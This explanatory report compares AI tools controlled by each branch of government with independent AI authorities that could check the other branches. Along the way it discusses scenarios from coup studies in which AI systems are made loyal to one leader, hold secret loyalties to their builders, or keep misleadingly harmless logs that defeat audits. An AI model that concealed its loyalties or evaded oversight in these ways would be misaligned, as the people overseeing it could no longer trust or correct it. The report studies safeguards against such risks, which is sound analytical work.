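# AI in the separation of powers: tools of each human branch, or authorities in their own right

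## The two designs and how to tell them apart

The separation of powers is the division of a government's work among institutions run by different people, usually a legislature that makes the laws, an executive that carries them out and courts that settle disputes about them. Governments can fit artificial intelligence (AI) into that division in two ways. Under branch-controlled AI, each branch or institution directs its own AI systems and only human officeholders make binding decisions, as when a legislature uses software to audit the budget. The alternative is an independent AI authority, an AI system whose own decision can block, reverse or compel an act of government without a human officeholder adopting it. Software that could release money over the president's objection would be an example.

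### Separation, checks and motives

Yuval Levin argues in *The Separation of Powers* that power should be divided because, if the same people write the law, enforce it and judge disputes about it, their will governs, and citizens have nowhere to turn when those people abuse their position. Elections alone do not solve this, because a genuine majority can put abusive people into an all-powerful office.

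However, separation alone does not give any branch the power to stop another. In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein breaks the doctrine into six prohibitions (the legislature may not exercise executive power, the legislature may not exercise judicial power, and so on) and observes that, understood this way, it has nothing to do with checks and balances. A check is one institution's power to stop, reverse, expose or punish what another does. Examples include the president's veto, impeachment, the Senate's vote on appointments and a court's power to halt an executive action. Each gives one branch a limited role in another's work. Levin explains this overlap as a defensive measure that the branches need to keep one another within their own roles.

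A check also does nothing if its holder will not use it. In *The Federalist No. 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that officeholders need "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the other branches. The means are legal powers. The motive comes from tying an officeholder's own standing to the rights of the office, so that a senator who lets a president ignore the Senate loses something personally. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He added that members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on the others for their pay, or their independence would be "merely nominal".

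These conditions translate to AI only in part. Training is the nearest thing an AI system has to appointment, and the contract that pays for its computers is the nearest thing to a salary. Motive is harder to translate, because a machine has no career to protect, only whatever its makers trained it to pursue. Levin, who was not writing about AI, calls government "not a machine but an arrangement of people" and says the constant friction between those people protects liberty. Branch-controlled AI keeps that friction and gives the people better tools, whereas an independent AI authority would replace human ambition with a trained disposition at one or more points. Sunstein's account allows such a change in principle, because he bases all six separations on empirical judgements about how institutions are likely to perform and accepts that those judgements may be wrong.

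This report compares the designs by two standards. The first is democratic accountability, the duty of those who hold power to explain their acts to the public or its representatives, who can correct or remove them. The explanation matters in its own right. Sunstein reads the Constitution as aiming at a deliberative democracy, where officials must justify what they do and cannot simply point to their authority.

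The other standard is resistance to capture. A checking body is captured when it keeps its formal role but comes to serve those it should check, or another narrow interest. A dispute over the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for the US Congress, illustrates the concern. In November 2026 the White House nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO for 15 years. Ueland was deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, whose spending freezes GAO had repeatedly found unlawful. According to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, he promised senators to be nonpartisan, but the ten-member commission that by statute recommends candidates had not carried out its usual lengthy review. A Senate committee advanced his nomination by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December. In an open letter quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances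 Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 540 former GAO employees warned that the staff could go on producing rigorous work "while losing the credibility that makes it useful to Congress".

Ueland might prove independent, since a nomination alone doesn't establish capture. But the letter's underlying point also matters for AI. A checking body can keep its staff, budget and methods and still stop being useful. An AI auditor could likewise stay accurate on most questions and fail on the few its controller cares about.

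### Why AI raises the question

Rulers, even dictators, have always needed soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence by letting a leader replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person.

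In one of Forethought's scenarios, set in civilian government, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch and demands that the systems put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. Every formal check still exists at the end, but the employees who might have refused an unlawful instruction are gone. Forethought considers this loss especially serious in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

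Forethought limits its argument to AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025 and in wide use inside government. It does not expect such systems to obey leaders slavishly by default, because many people will press for them to respect laws and ethical norms. But it worries that leaders have strong incentives to push for such obedience, that a crisis would weaken scrutiny, and that nobody has specified well what the systems should do when legal authorities disagree.

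That last difficulty bears on the word "alignment". Aligned AI reliably does what someone meant it to do, but the word doesn't specify whose intentions count. Forethought points out that developers could succeed in aligning a system and align it to a handful of people. In a milder case, Ueland suggested in April 2026 that AI might review executive orders and budget memos to keep them consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent", according to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*. A system that did this perfectly would be well aligned, and it would also be an instrument of the presidency. That is unobjectionable in the president's own budget office, but it would amount to capture if the same system set GAO's priorities.

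People who accept Forethought's diagnosis can still draw opposite conclusions about design. One response is to keep humans in every post with the power to make binding decisions, so that someone can still refuse. Another is to build refusal into AI systems, either through an independent AI authority or through law-following AI, which serves its user but is designed to refuse illegal acts. An AI system secretly loyal to whoever built it could undermine either design.

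### One dispute under both designs

A president's refusal to spend money that the legislature has approved makes a good test, because much of the evidence is arithmetic and some of the law is in dispute. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* describes the procedure under the 1974 US statute of that name. A president who wants to cancel funds sends Congress a special message and may hold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session. Unless Congress passes a bill approving the cancellation in that time, the money must go back to the agencies to spend. If the money is still withheld, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may sue in a federal court in Washington.

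On 25 September 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left, President Trump sent a message proposing to cancel about $810 million across 11 accounts. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) reported that some $567 million of it came from programmes for refugees and other non-citizens. The money would expire long before the 45 days ran out, which made the proposal a pocket rescission. The House was out of session until after the November election, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. Within four days, GAO's lawyers concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders, that the Act does not let a president hold money past its expiry date. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee and belongs to the president's own party, wrote that OMB "does not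 get to decide which programs are worth funding". She was defending her institution's powers, which is the motive Madison described.

Suppose each branch has capable AI of its own. The legislature's system compares what Congress appropriated with what agencies have paid out, as GAO's analysts already do by hand. *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO*, from Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports that the analysts found payments for Head Start, a federal preschool programme, ran at roughly 65 percent of the previous year's level from mid-January to mid-April 2025. Another agency did not answer GAO's questions, so for GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) the analysts pieced together evidence of the withholding from sworn testimony, court cases, a public spending database and the agency's own website. AI could run such comparisons for every account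 every day.

A gap in the figures does not prove a violation. GAO has also examined some suspected impoundments, including a pause in an Interior Department water-recycling programme, and found nothing unlawful. So in the branch-controlled design, people take over at this point. Elected members read the finding, ask the administration for its explanation and vote on whether to sue. (Current American law gives the power to sue to the unelected comptroller general.) The executive's lawyers prepare a defence with the executive's AI. A judge hears both sides, uses the court's own AI to search precedents and test the figures, and signs a ruling. Budget officials then release the money or appeal.

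The weak point of this design is that each of these people can also do nothing. In November, Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* (2026) noted that GAO had found repeated violations but had not sued over them. Others had sued, but Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) explained that on 13 August 2025 a majority of an appeals panel held that suits over impounded funds belonged to the comptroller general under the 1974 Act and could not proceed as ordinary administrative cases. The litigation continued after that. While such a ruling stands, the check depends on one office's willingness to sue. Better detection software would not have changed this, since GAO already knew about the impounded funds.

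An independent AI authority would not depend on anyone's willingness to vote or sue. It would read the appropriation, see the hold and act before the deadline. If the authority *orders* the payment, budget officials must still carry out the order, and they can refuse and let a court decide. If it *executes* the payment through its own access to the Treasury's systems, it can act on its reading of the law without any official's involvement. Forethought worried about a ruler who no longer needs people who could refuse, and this second design would put the authority checking the ruler in the same position.

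Whether that is an improvement depends on how clear the law is. In 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him, giving heavy weight to his authority over foreign affairs. GAO read the Act the same way then as it did in 2026. An AI authority that followed GAO's reading would have paid out billions that the Court allowed the president to withhold, and the money might have been impossible to recover. Waiting for the courts would have avoided that error but lost most of the AI's advantage in speed.

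### Four questions and four grades of power

Four questions show which design a government has: who can start the check, whose decision binds, who can overrule that decision, and who can retrain the system or switch it off. The fourth question always involves the supplier, meaning the company or agency that trains, updates or hosts an AI system and so keeps some control over it. These questions are needed because an official title, such as the title of minister that Albania's government has given an AI system, does not by itself show what the system can do. The answers change as the system's power rises through four grades. In the table, "blocking" includes compelling, because an order to release money blocks the withholding of it.

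| Grade of power | Who can start the check | Whose decision binds | Who can overrule it | Who can retrain or switch off the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | The official who asks | The official's | The official can ignore the advice; courts can review the official's decision | The branch that uses it, and the supplier |
| Alerting an official | The system, by sending a notice | The official's | The official can decline to act; courts can review any action taken | The branch that uses it, and the supplier |
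| Blocking unless overruled | The system | The system's, until a human body sets it aside | The body that the law names | Whoever the law names, and the supplier |
| Blocking with no override | The system | The system's | Nobody | Whoever the law names, and the supplier |

An AI is an authority in its own right if it can block an action, and a tool of a human branch if it can only advise or raise alerts. When the AI is a tool, a human officeholder still makes the binding decision, however good the AI is. This is true even if the official signs every recommendation unread, but the human decision is then a formality, and the government has drifted towards the other design without passing a law.

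Alerting deserves more attention than its low rank suggests, because much depends on who receives the alert. If the system notifies only a committee chair, and the chair belongs to the president's party, one person can bury the finding. If it notifies every member at once, or publishes the finding, burying it becomes much harder, even though the system's output still binds nobody. Someone tampering with a system at this grade would probably suppress alerts, since an official can reject a bad alert but has no reason to question one that never arrived.

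An AI block that a named human body can override, or set aside, changes which side wins when nobody acts. Under the pocket rescission of 2026, the president gained from inaction because the money lapsed unless someone forced its release within five days. If an AI system had blocked the rescission, the money would have been released unless the overriding body intervened. The outcome would then have depended largely on whether that body could meet in time. If the law had required both chambers of Congress to vote for an override, the House's absence would have left no practical way to override the AI's decision during those five days.

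Where the law provides no way to override an AI system's decisions, anyone who can retrain the system can still change its next decision, and can do so less visibly than a legislature voting to overrule it. If nobody can retrain the system or switch it off, nobody can correct its mistakes. A defender of unreviewable AI authority has to accept one of these outcomes or propose shared control over retraining, such as requiring the consent of two branches.

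The same question rules out the shortcut of building the separation of powers inside the software. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (Edward Chang, 2025) proposes three components for making language models (AI systems that generate text) behave ethically. The language model is the "executive" and produces the content. DIKE, the "legislative" component, sets ethical limits, and ERIS, the "judicial" component, challenges how those limits apply in a particular cultural context. Chang's related book, *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), explains that separating ethical evaluation from knowledge generation should stop the one from degrading the other. The book credits the arrangement with "internal accountability structures". Chang describes the studies behind the framework as preliminary.

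The split may well catch errors that a single model would miss, but it does not separate powers in the constitutional sense if one operator controls every module. That operator could loosen DIKE's limits, retrain ERIS to accept the change and restart the language model, and nothing in the modules would prevent this. Madison wanted the branches to contain different people who depended on one another as little as possible for their appointments and pay. Three branches of government that rent their AI from one supplier move somewhat closer to the single-operator case, unless each can inspect its own system and refuse the supplier's updates.

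## The constitutional argument for giving each branch its own AI

The case for branch-controlled AI starts from a prediction that the executive will gain far more from AI than the legislature or the courts if nobody intervenes. Most legal scholars who make this prediction want Congress and the courts to have better AI of their own, and some also want Congress to decide which systems the executive may use.

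### How AI could strengthen a president

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, describes five mechanisms. Four widen what a president can do, and one tightens the president's control over how officials carry it out. He claims that all five fit within current constitutional doctrine and need only technology that exists now or will exist within a few years.

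Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers. American courts usually defer to presidents in a crisis, and in the past these powers were limited because crises ended. AI makes it easier for foreign adversaries to attack power grids and banks, so the threat may never recede. In his example, a president responds to such an attack by ordering AI monitoring of network traffic and automatic screening of financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next one.

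Automated enforcement would change what statutes do even if Congress never amended them. Legislators set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors will pursue serious cases and ignore trivial ones. If an AI system found every visa overstay and started proceedings against each person, the government would punish many more people than Congress expected. A president might even argue that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully requires such enforcement.

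AI also makes propaganda easy to produce. The First Amendment does not limit what the government itself says, or how often. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in which a parent worried about crime reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while the law student next door reads that it violates due process. An investigation loses much of its force if the public cannot agree on the basic facts.

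Secrecy protects the president's security systems from scrutiny. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, discusses her image of opaque AI inside the ordinary secrecy of national security. Speed makes scrutiny harder still. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a military AI system detects a probe of the electricity grid and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of it afterwards, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day from television. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI seems to weaken two of the checks that still work on classified activity, leaks and tension between agencies.

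The fifth mechanism is control over the bureaucracy, which Rozenshtein finds the most dramatic. Under the theory of the unitary executive, all executive authority belongs to the president, but one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. An AI system trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could supervise them instead. Officials would submit each memo or decision to the system, and White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its answers and correct the system.

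In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation published by the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein called the system an "oracle" that officials must consult. Goldsmith asked how it could have decided on a second strike against a boat near Venezuela, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. But he said the oracle only has to follow the president's wishes better than today's employees do in the many decisions that no political appointee watches. It would not be hard to build a model that scores asylum applications and that the White House can set to be strict or lenient.

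Rozenshtein also conceded some points about the evidence. In the lecture, he cited the use of a language model to sort federal employees' emails by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team set up by the Trump administration, but he told Goldsmith he did not know how far DOGE had got. Goldsmith also doubted that the government was competent enough to build a complete oracle within three to five years, and Rozenshtein largely agreed. That leaves his more modest claim that even a president who is 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal. This seems plausible, and it is enough to justify thinking about the other branches.

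Goldsmith's harder question was why any of this is undemocratic, when voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling lets presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and probably members of most other commissions that wield executive power. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Court held that only the removal power keeps such officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

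If accountability consists only of that chain, an oracle perfects it, which Rozenshtein treats as a reason to doubt the theory. But accountability also includes a duty to explain decisions, and an oracle makes that duty hard to fulfill. Congress can summon an official who refused a wetlands permit and ask why. If the oracle made the decision, the official only complied and the president never considered the permit, so neither can give reasons of their own.

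DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* and expects a larger gain in power from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office than from sending the president's preferences down. The president would consult a central interface connected to separate AI agents, perhaps one for each department, that draw on classified and unclassified data. Keeping the agents' data separate would stop one agent's invented fact from spreading to the others.

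Few rules would bind such a model, because most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. DiNapoli finds some limits. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of Americans' data, and the Presidential Records Act would cover some of the model's records. Congress could make funding conditional on preserving the model's prompts, outputs and logs. Some duties belong to the president alone, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. DiNapoli cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned. A president who did the same would still sign every order, so Congress would need the logs to find out whether the president or the model had made the decision.

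### Why Congress and the courts would fall behind

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives three reasons for expecting the executive to gain the most from AI. First, AI is a centralising technology, because one institution can control data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more easily than it can control millions of workers. Second, the executive has a single head who can decide how to use AI, whereas members of Congress divide by party and seldom defend Congress as an institution. Third, the executive has more work to automate.

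They then argue that automation would weaken the existing checks. Besides removing employees who might refuse an unlawful order, it would remove those who expose wrongdoing such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI systems will not expose wrongdoing by default, since their builders will design them to keep the government's secrets. Automated action may also be over too quickly for a judge to stop it, leaving injured people to seek compensation, which is difficult to win from the federal government. If a government system hacked someone's computer, the victim might not even know whom to sue.

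O'Keefe and colleagues suggest advancing AI for the other branches faster, especially for the courts, to preserve the constitutional balance. They pose this as a question for further research and leave open which tools would help judges without compromising other judicial values. AI might, for example, help members of both parties negotiate and draft a bill quickly after an abuse comes to light, or audit an executive system without revealing its secrets. Judges with expertise comparable to an agency's would have less reason to defer to it.

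Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that today's checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not carry over to AI. She wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have the most capable AI, as well as the executive. Forethought's study of coups, which she co-wrote, recommends sharing powerful strategic capabilities with both the executive and the legislature.

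Under these proposals, the people in the checking branches remain accountable. A senator who relies on AI to draft a bill must still vote on it and face the voters. A judge who uses AI to check an agency's figures must still publish reasons, which a higher court can reject. Congress can also impeach a judge who abuses the office.

Better tools, though, help a branch only where it is held back by a lack of analysis. In the spending disputes, GAO had already found the violations, but no one was willing to act on them. A legislature that can analyse a harmful system in an hour may still need months to pass a law against it, and the president can veto the law. This is a reason to have Congress decide before a system is deployed.

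### Congressional approval before deployment

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) sets out such a scheme. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote it during a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense. He starts from the Senate's power to confirm the heads of departments. It made sense for senators to examine only the top officials, because any one subordinate could do limited harm. If a few AI systems come to do the work of a whole department, their design will matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

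O'Keefe thinks rules written in advance are not enough. An AI that follows the law could still exploit gaps in it. Legislators also cannot define good judgement in a statute, but they are used to assessing it in individual nominees at confirmation hearings, and O'Keefe thinks they could assess a particular AI system in much the same way.

His main example is a system the Justice Department might want to use, which combines data from many agencies with purchased data, camera footage and records such as mortgage applications. It identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. The system might catch many criminals, but it could also let a government investigate its opponents and ignore its allies, and defendants rarely succeed in proving such selective prosecution.

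1. Congress lists the protected uses, meaning the functions where abuse would threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would come too late. O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Many agencies would fall outside the list altogether.
2. A statute bans AI from those uses unless Congress authorises it. Employees who wilfully break the ban, and vendors who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties. The statute exempts narrow AI, which poses less risk of displacing civil servants on a large scale, and it exempts development and testing.
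3. The Justice Department builds and tests a prototype, and asks the relevant committees which tests they want to see. Congress pays generously for this stage, because vendors might otherwise avoid a product that Congress could reject.
4. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the models, the safeguards and the test results. It also states who may operate the system, for what purposes, and what the department will report.
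5. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and votes on it as an ordinary bill. The president then signs the bill, or Congress enacts it over a veto.
6. The act specifies which later changes the department may make. Repairs, better interfaces and stronger security could go ahead, but adapting the system to a riskier use could not. Congress might allow a small deployment at first and expand it as confidence grew.
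7. In risky cases the approval expires on a set date, and a breach of any required safeguard can void it entirely.

The main effect is to change what happens when Congress does nothing. Without such a statute, the executive can generally deploy a system unless Congress passes a law prohibiting it, which the president can veto. Under O'Keefe's scheme, the system cannot be used until both chambers approve it. The scheme also makes identifiable people accountable for a bad deployment: the president who proposed it, the members who voted for it and the officials authorised to run the system.

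The ban would be hard to enact. Rozenshtein points out that any president can veto limits on presidential power. Justice Gorsuch similarly wrote in *Slaughter* that taking powers back from the agencies might require a veto-proof majority. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests a more promising route through the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass and a president would be reluctant to veto over one clause.

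### An expert office that answers only to Congress

Members of Congress could not assess these proposals unaided. O'Keefe therefore wants a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), loosely modelled on the defunct Office of Technology Assessment. It would have separate staffs for the majority and minority parties and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, with strong protections for the minority's share. CAIRO could run some tests itself but would rely heavily on tests by outsiders and the executive, so its experts would have to be good at finding flaws in other people's tests. Members could try prototypes in a secure setting, and staff with security clearances would examine classified systems.

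O'Keefe insists that Congress alone should control this office, and recent events support him. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, but he admits that agencies can capture the inspectors general who oversee them. A president can also dismiss inspectors general. Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025) reported that Trump had fired or demoted at least 20 of them since returning to office. GAO was better placed to resist the White House. It refused when the White House tried to embed a DOGE team there, saying that it belongs to the legislative branch and that executive orders do not apply to it.

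One weakness of GAO is that the president nominates its head. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that the previous comptroller general, Gene Dodaro, took office in 2010 after a year-long process involving both parties and both chambers, and after interviews with 13 applicants. The White House nominated Eric Ueland without a comparable process. The Contrarian's *Congress Can’t Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog* argues that Congress alone should choose GAO's head, and the same reasoning applies to CAIRO.

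Dividing the staff by party should also make CAIRO harder to capture, since the president's allies would have to win over the minority's experts as well as the majority's. But the two staffs may publish conflicting reports, and each party will believe its own. An office inside Congress also cannot give orders to the executive. Russell Vought, who heads the president's budget office, told agencies to treat GAO's legal opinions as non-binding, and an official could dismiss CAIRO's findings in the same way. Elected members would have to vote on the findings to give them force.

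### Logs, alerts and audits

Approval determines what a system may do, but overseers also need to know how officials use it. Forethought proposes keeping comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI and giving them the legal status of federal records. AI systems would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that reviews intelligence surveillance. GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security, and whistleblowers in that field would gain the right to speak to Congress.

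Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search. But an executive that controls a system could train it to leave misleadingly harmless records, so the records need an outside check. Forethought's study of coups recommends giving independent auditors enough access to verify what AI developers disclose, including access to a model's internals and training data, which might reveal a hidden loyalty.

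Suppose an official asks O'Keefe's crime-detection system to investigate the donors of an opposition party. The log records the request and the official's name. A separate auditing system compares the request with the purposes Congress approved and notifies the oversight committee. Its members question the official in a hearing, and Congress can then cut the system's funding or let its approval lapse. The software only supplies evidence, and the official has to explain the request to legislators whom voters can remove.

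Such notices should not go only to the committee's chair. Forethought, in its study of coups, asks developers to share sensitive information with several legislators from every major party, and the same rule would suit alerts within government.

Hadshar warned Qureshi that a safeguard against one group can strengthen another. Audits for secret loyalties might stop an AI company from seizing power, but they could also leave a well-meaning company unable to disable systems that a government was misusing. She compared the problem to drafting the US Constitution, where adding each check meant asking what would restrain it. Giving one auditor access to every government log would likewise create a new concentration of knowledge, which is a reason to have more than one auditor.

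### Whether the human checks would work

All these proposals depend on legislators wanting to check the president, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that party motivates members of Congress more than institutional pride does. Events in 2026 support this. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes Trump's second term as largely unrestrained while Republicans held both chambers. After Democrats won both in November, they planned to use the legal powers Congress already had to investigate the Justice Department's independence and the president's business interests.

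The same events also show that party rivalry provides some of the check Madison expected from institutional ambition, at least when government is divided. Under one-party control the check is weaker, though not absent. According to WFTV, the Republican senator Thom Tillis said he would oppose putting Ueland in a group vote with other nominees, and Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* reported that two more Republicans, John Curtis and Susan Collins, might not support Ueland. The best reply to the objection is to equip the minority, as CAIRO's divided staff and alerts to every party would do. A minority with good evidence can embarrass a president and prepare for the next election, but it usually cannot stop him, so under one-party control branch-controlled AI would expose more abuses than it prevented.

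Sometimes the majority in Congress agrees with the president and so doesn't act. A Congress that wanted mass immigration enforcement could knowingly approve the system that Rozenshtein fears. That policy would still be accountable if the next majority could undo it, since the voters' representatives chose it in a public vote and voters can replace them. Trump told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats took Congress, so a Democratic majority would need two-thirds of each chamber to repeal an approval with no end date. If the approval expired after two years, that majority could end it by not renewing it. The scheme can't stop a president and a majority who agree to entrench themselves, though, because they could repeal the ban.

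Courts face a different problem, because they cannot enforce their own rulings. The marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department, and even a judge with excellent AI would still depend on them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design the executive's AI to comply automatically with court orders, and perhaps with congressional subpoenas. This would still be branch-controlled AI, since a human judge would make the decision and the software would carry it out. But the software would have to interpret the order. If a judge ordered an agency to resume payments "promptly", for example, it would have to determine how soon that meant.

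The executive could also retrain the system to ignore judges. Congress could make compliance with court orders a condition of approval. A system that disobeyed would then lose its authorisation, and anyone who knowingly kept it running would risk prosecution. But the president can pardon federal crimes, so the threat of prosecution would be weaker if the president wanted the system to disobey. Courts would still depend on officials willing to obey them, and an automated executive would have fewer such officials.

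Approval could also slow useful deployments. O'Keefe writes that perhaps the most compelling objection to his scheme is that it asks an unpopular, gridlocked Congress to judge complex technical systems, and he accepts that this dysfunction could weaken the government's capacity to act. A useful system might sit idle for years or become a bargaining chip. He replies that automating the executive without more aggressive congressional oversight would almost certainly end in disaster. He cites early Congresses as a precedent for such detailed control, since they set military spending down to the number of soldiers and their rations. CAIRO would supply the expertise Congress lacks, though he doubts that this would be enough to get Congress to act. Forethought concedes in its policy ideas that such rules could slow adoption and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition, so it prefers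 safeguards that cause little delay. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* recommends more technical staff and simpler procurement, which would also speed up safe deployments.

Replacing the model inside an approved system is the hardest case. AI companies release new models several times a year, and a new model may behave differently under the same safeguards. O'Keefe's examples of permitted and forbidden changes do not settle whether a department could replace the model. Requiring an act of Congress for every new model would leave prosecutors using outdated software, possibly with known security flaws. But if the department could change models freely, the tests that Congress relied on would soon describe a system no longer in use. Congress could allow a replacement once it had passed the original tests and CAIRO had checked the results, which would perhaps take weeks rather than months. The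 executive would still have an incentive to call each replacement urgent, and Rozenshtein expects competition with China to be a constant argument against waiting for Congress.

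## The argument over AI that holds checking power itself

AI controlled by a branch of government always leaves the final step to people. Software can find an unlawful hold on spending, but a committee chair, a comptroller general or a judge has to act on it. An independent AI authority would act without them. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) finds no established literature directly on giving a far more capable AI a limited governing role. The case for such a role therefore draws on older arguments about courts, central banks and rule by experts.

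### What an AI authority could do better

A president can pressure officials through their careers, families and party ties. An AI system has none of these. If it is instructed to block a hold on spending whenever the figures and the statute meet a set condition, it should do so under any president. This will appeal to anyone who doubts that ambition still leads members of Congress to defend their institution, as Madison expected it to.

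However, fear also keeps officials within the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system running the prison did the same, he could sue nobody, because the relevant statute covers only persons, the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state in this example is immune. An AI authority would leave the same gap, and although threats could not push it into breaking the law, penalties could not deter it from doing so.

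A victim would at least want compensation. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that Spanish law already allows fines against investment funds, which hold their own assets although they are not legal persons. Lawmakers could attach a similar pool of money to an AI authority. Fines would not deter the software, but they would give whoever paid into the pool a reason to reduce the software's errors.

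Party loyalty affects how officials read the law. People could test an AI system for this bias before it takes office by giving it the same file twice, changing only the president's party, and seeing whether the answer changed. Nobody can do this with a judge. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents already interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. But a system that writes plausible opinions does not yet deserve the power to bind a government. When one judge misreads a statute, other judges can disagree, whereas a single AI authority would repeat its misreading in every case until someone corrected it.

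Speed is another advantage when delay decides the outcome, as in the pocket rescission of 2026. A legislature might also use an AI authority to bind future rulers. Before an election, neither party knows who will hold the presidency, so both may accept strict rules that one of them would reject a year later. If the law required two branches to agree before anyone retrained the system, a new president could not make it more lenient by appointing a friend. The system could also become hard to remove for practical reasons. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system, train staff to work with it and build other software that assumes it will keep running. This dependence would make it harder for a hostile president to remove a good authority and for a legislature to remove a bad one.

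These practical points rest on a claim about legitimacy. If institutions deserve obedience because they produce just results, then a system that reliably produced better results than officials could have legitimate authority for that reason alone. Rost finds serious faults in this argument but considers it the strongest defence of AI rule. He also discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On Raz's account, people need not understand how the authority reasons, but they must be able to judge its record.

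Rost, drawing on the philosopher David Estlund, replies that knowing more does not give anyone the right to rule. A brilliant accountant, for example, has no authority to collect taxes. Another reply is that a track record is useful only if somebody else can assess it. Legislators could build up a record for an AI spending authority by running it for several years without any power and comparing its conclusions with later court rulings. They could not do this for a system meant to identify threats to the constitution, because people would still be arguing about the right answers decades later. The argument from results therefore supports AI authority over a few questions with checkable answers, and gets weaker as the questions become more political.

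### Consent, and how long it lasts

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that governments already use algorithms to allocate welfare, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk, often with little basis in statute. They consider these uses acts of rule and ask who authorised them. Drawing on early modern Protestant political thought, in which rulers hold power under a covenant with the people, they argue that the people must take part in authorising public power. They think representative communities, such as tribal governments and tenant councils, should be able to accept or reject the systems that affect them. They also argue that individuals may resist a system that intrudes on their conscience or credibly threatens to.

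This objection shows that nobody should create an AI authority by buying software or signing an executive order, but not that a people could never authorise one. Legislatures already delegate power to unelected bodies, and after a public debate they could pass a statute that defined the system's task and limits.

The right to refuse is harder to apply to AI that checks officeholders. A town can sensibly decline an algorithm that would rank its tenants, but a check could not restrain a president who was free to decline it. The right therefore has to belong to the people a system's decisions affect, not to the officeholders it restrains.

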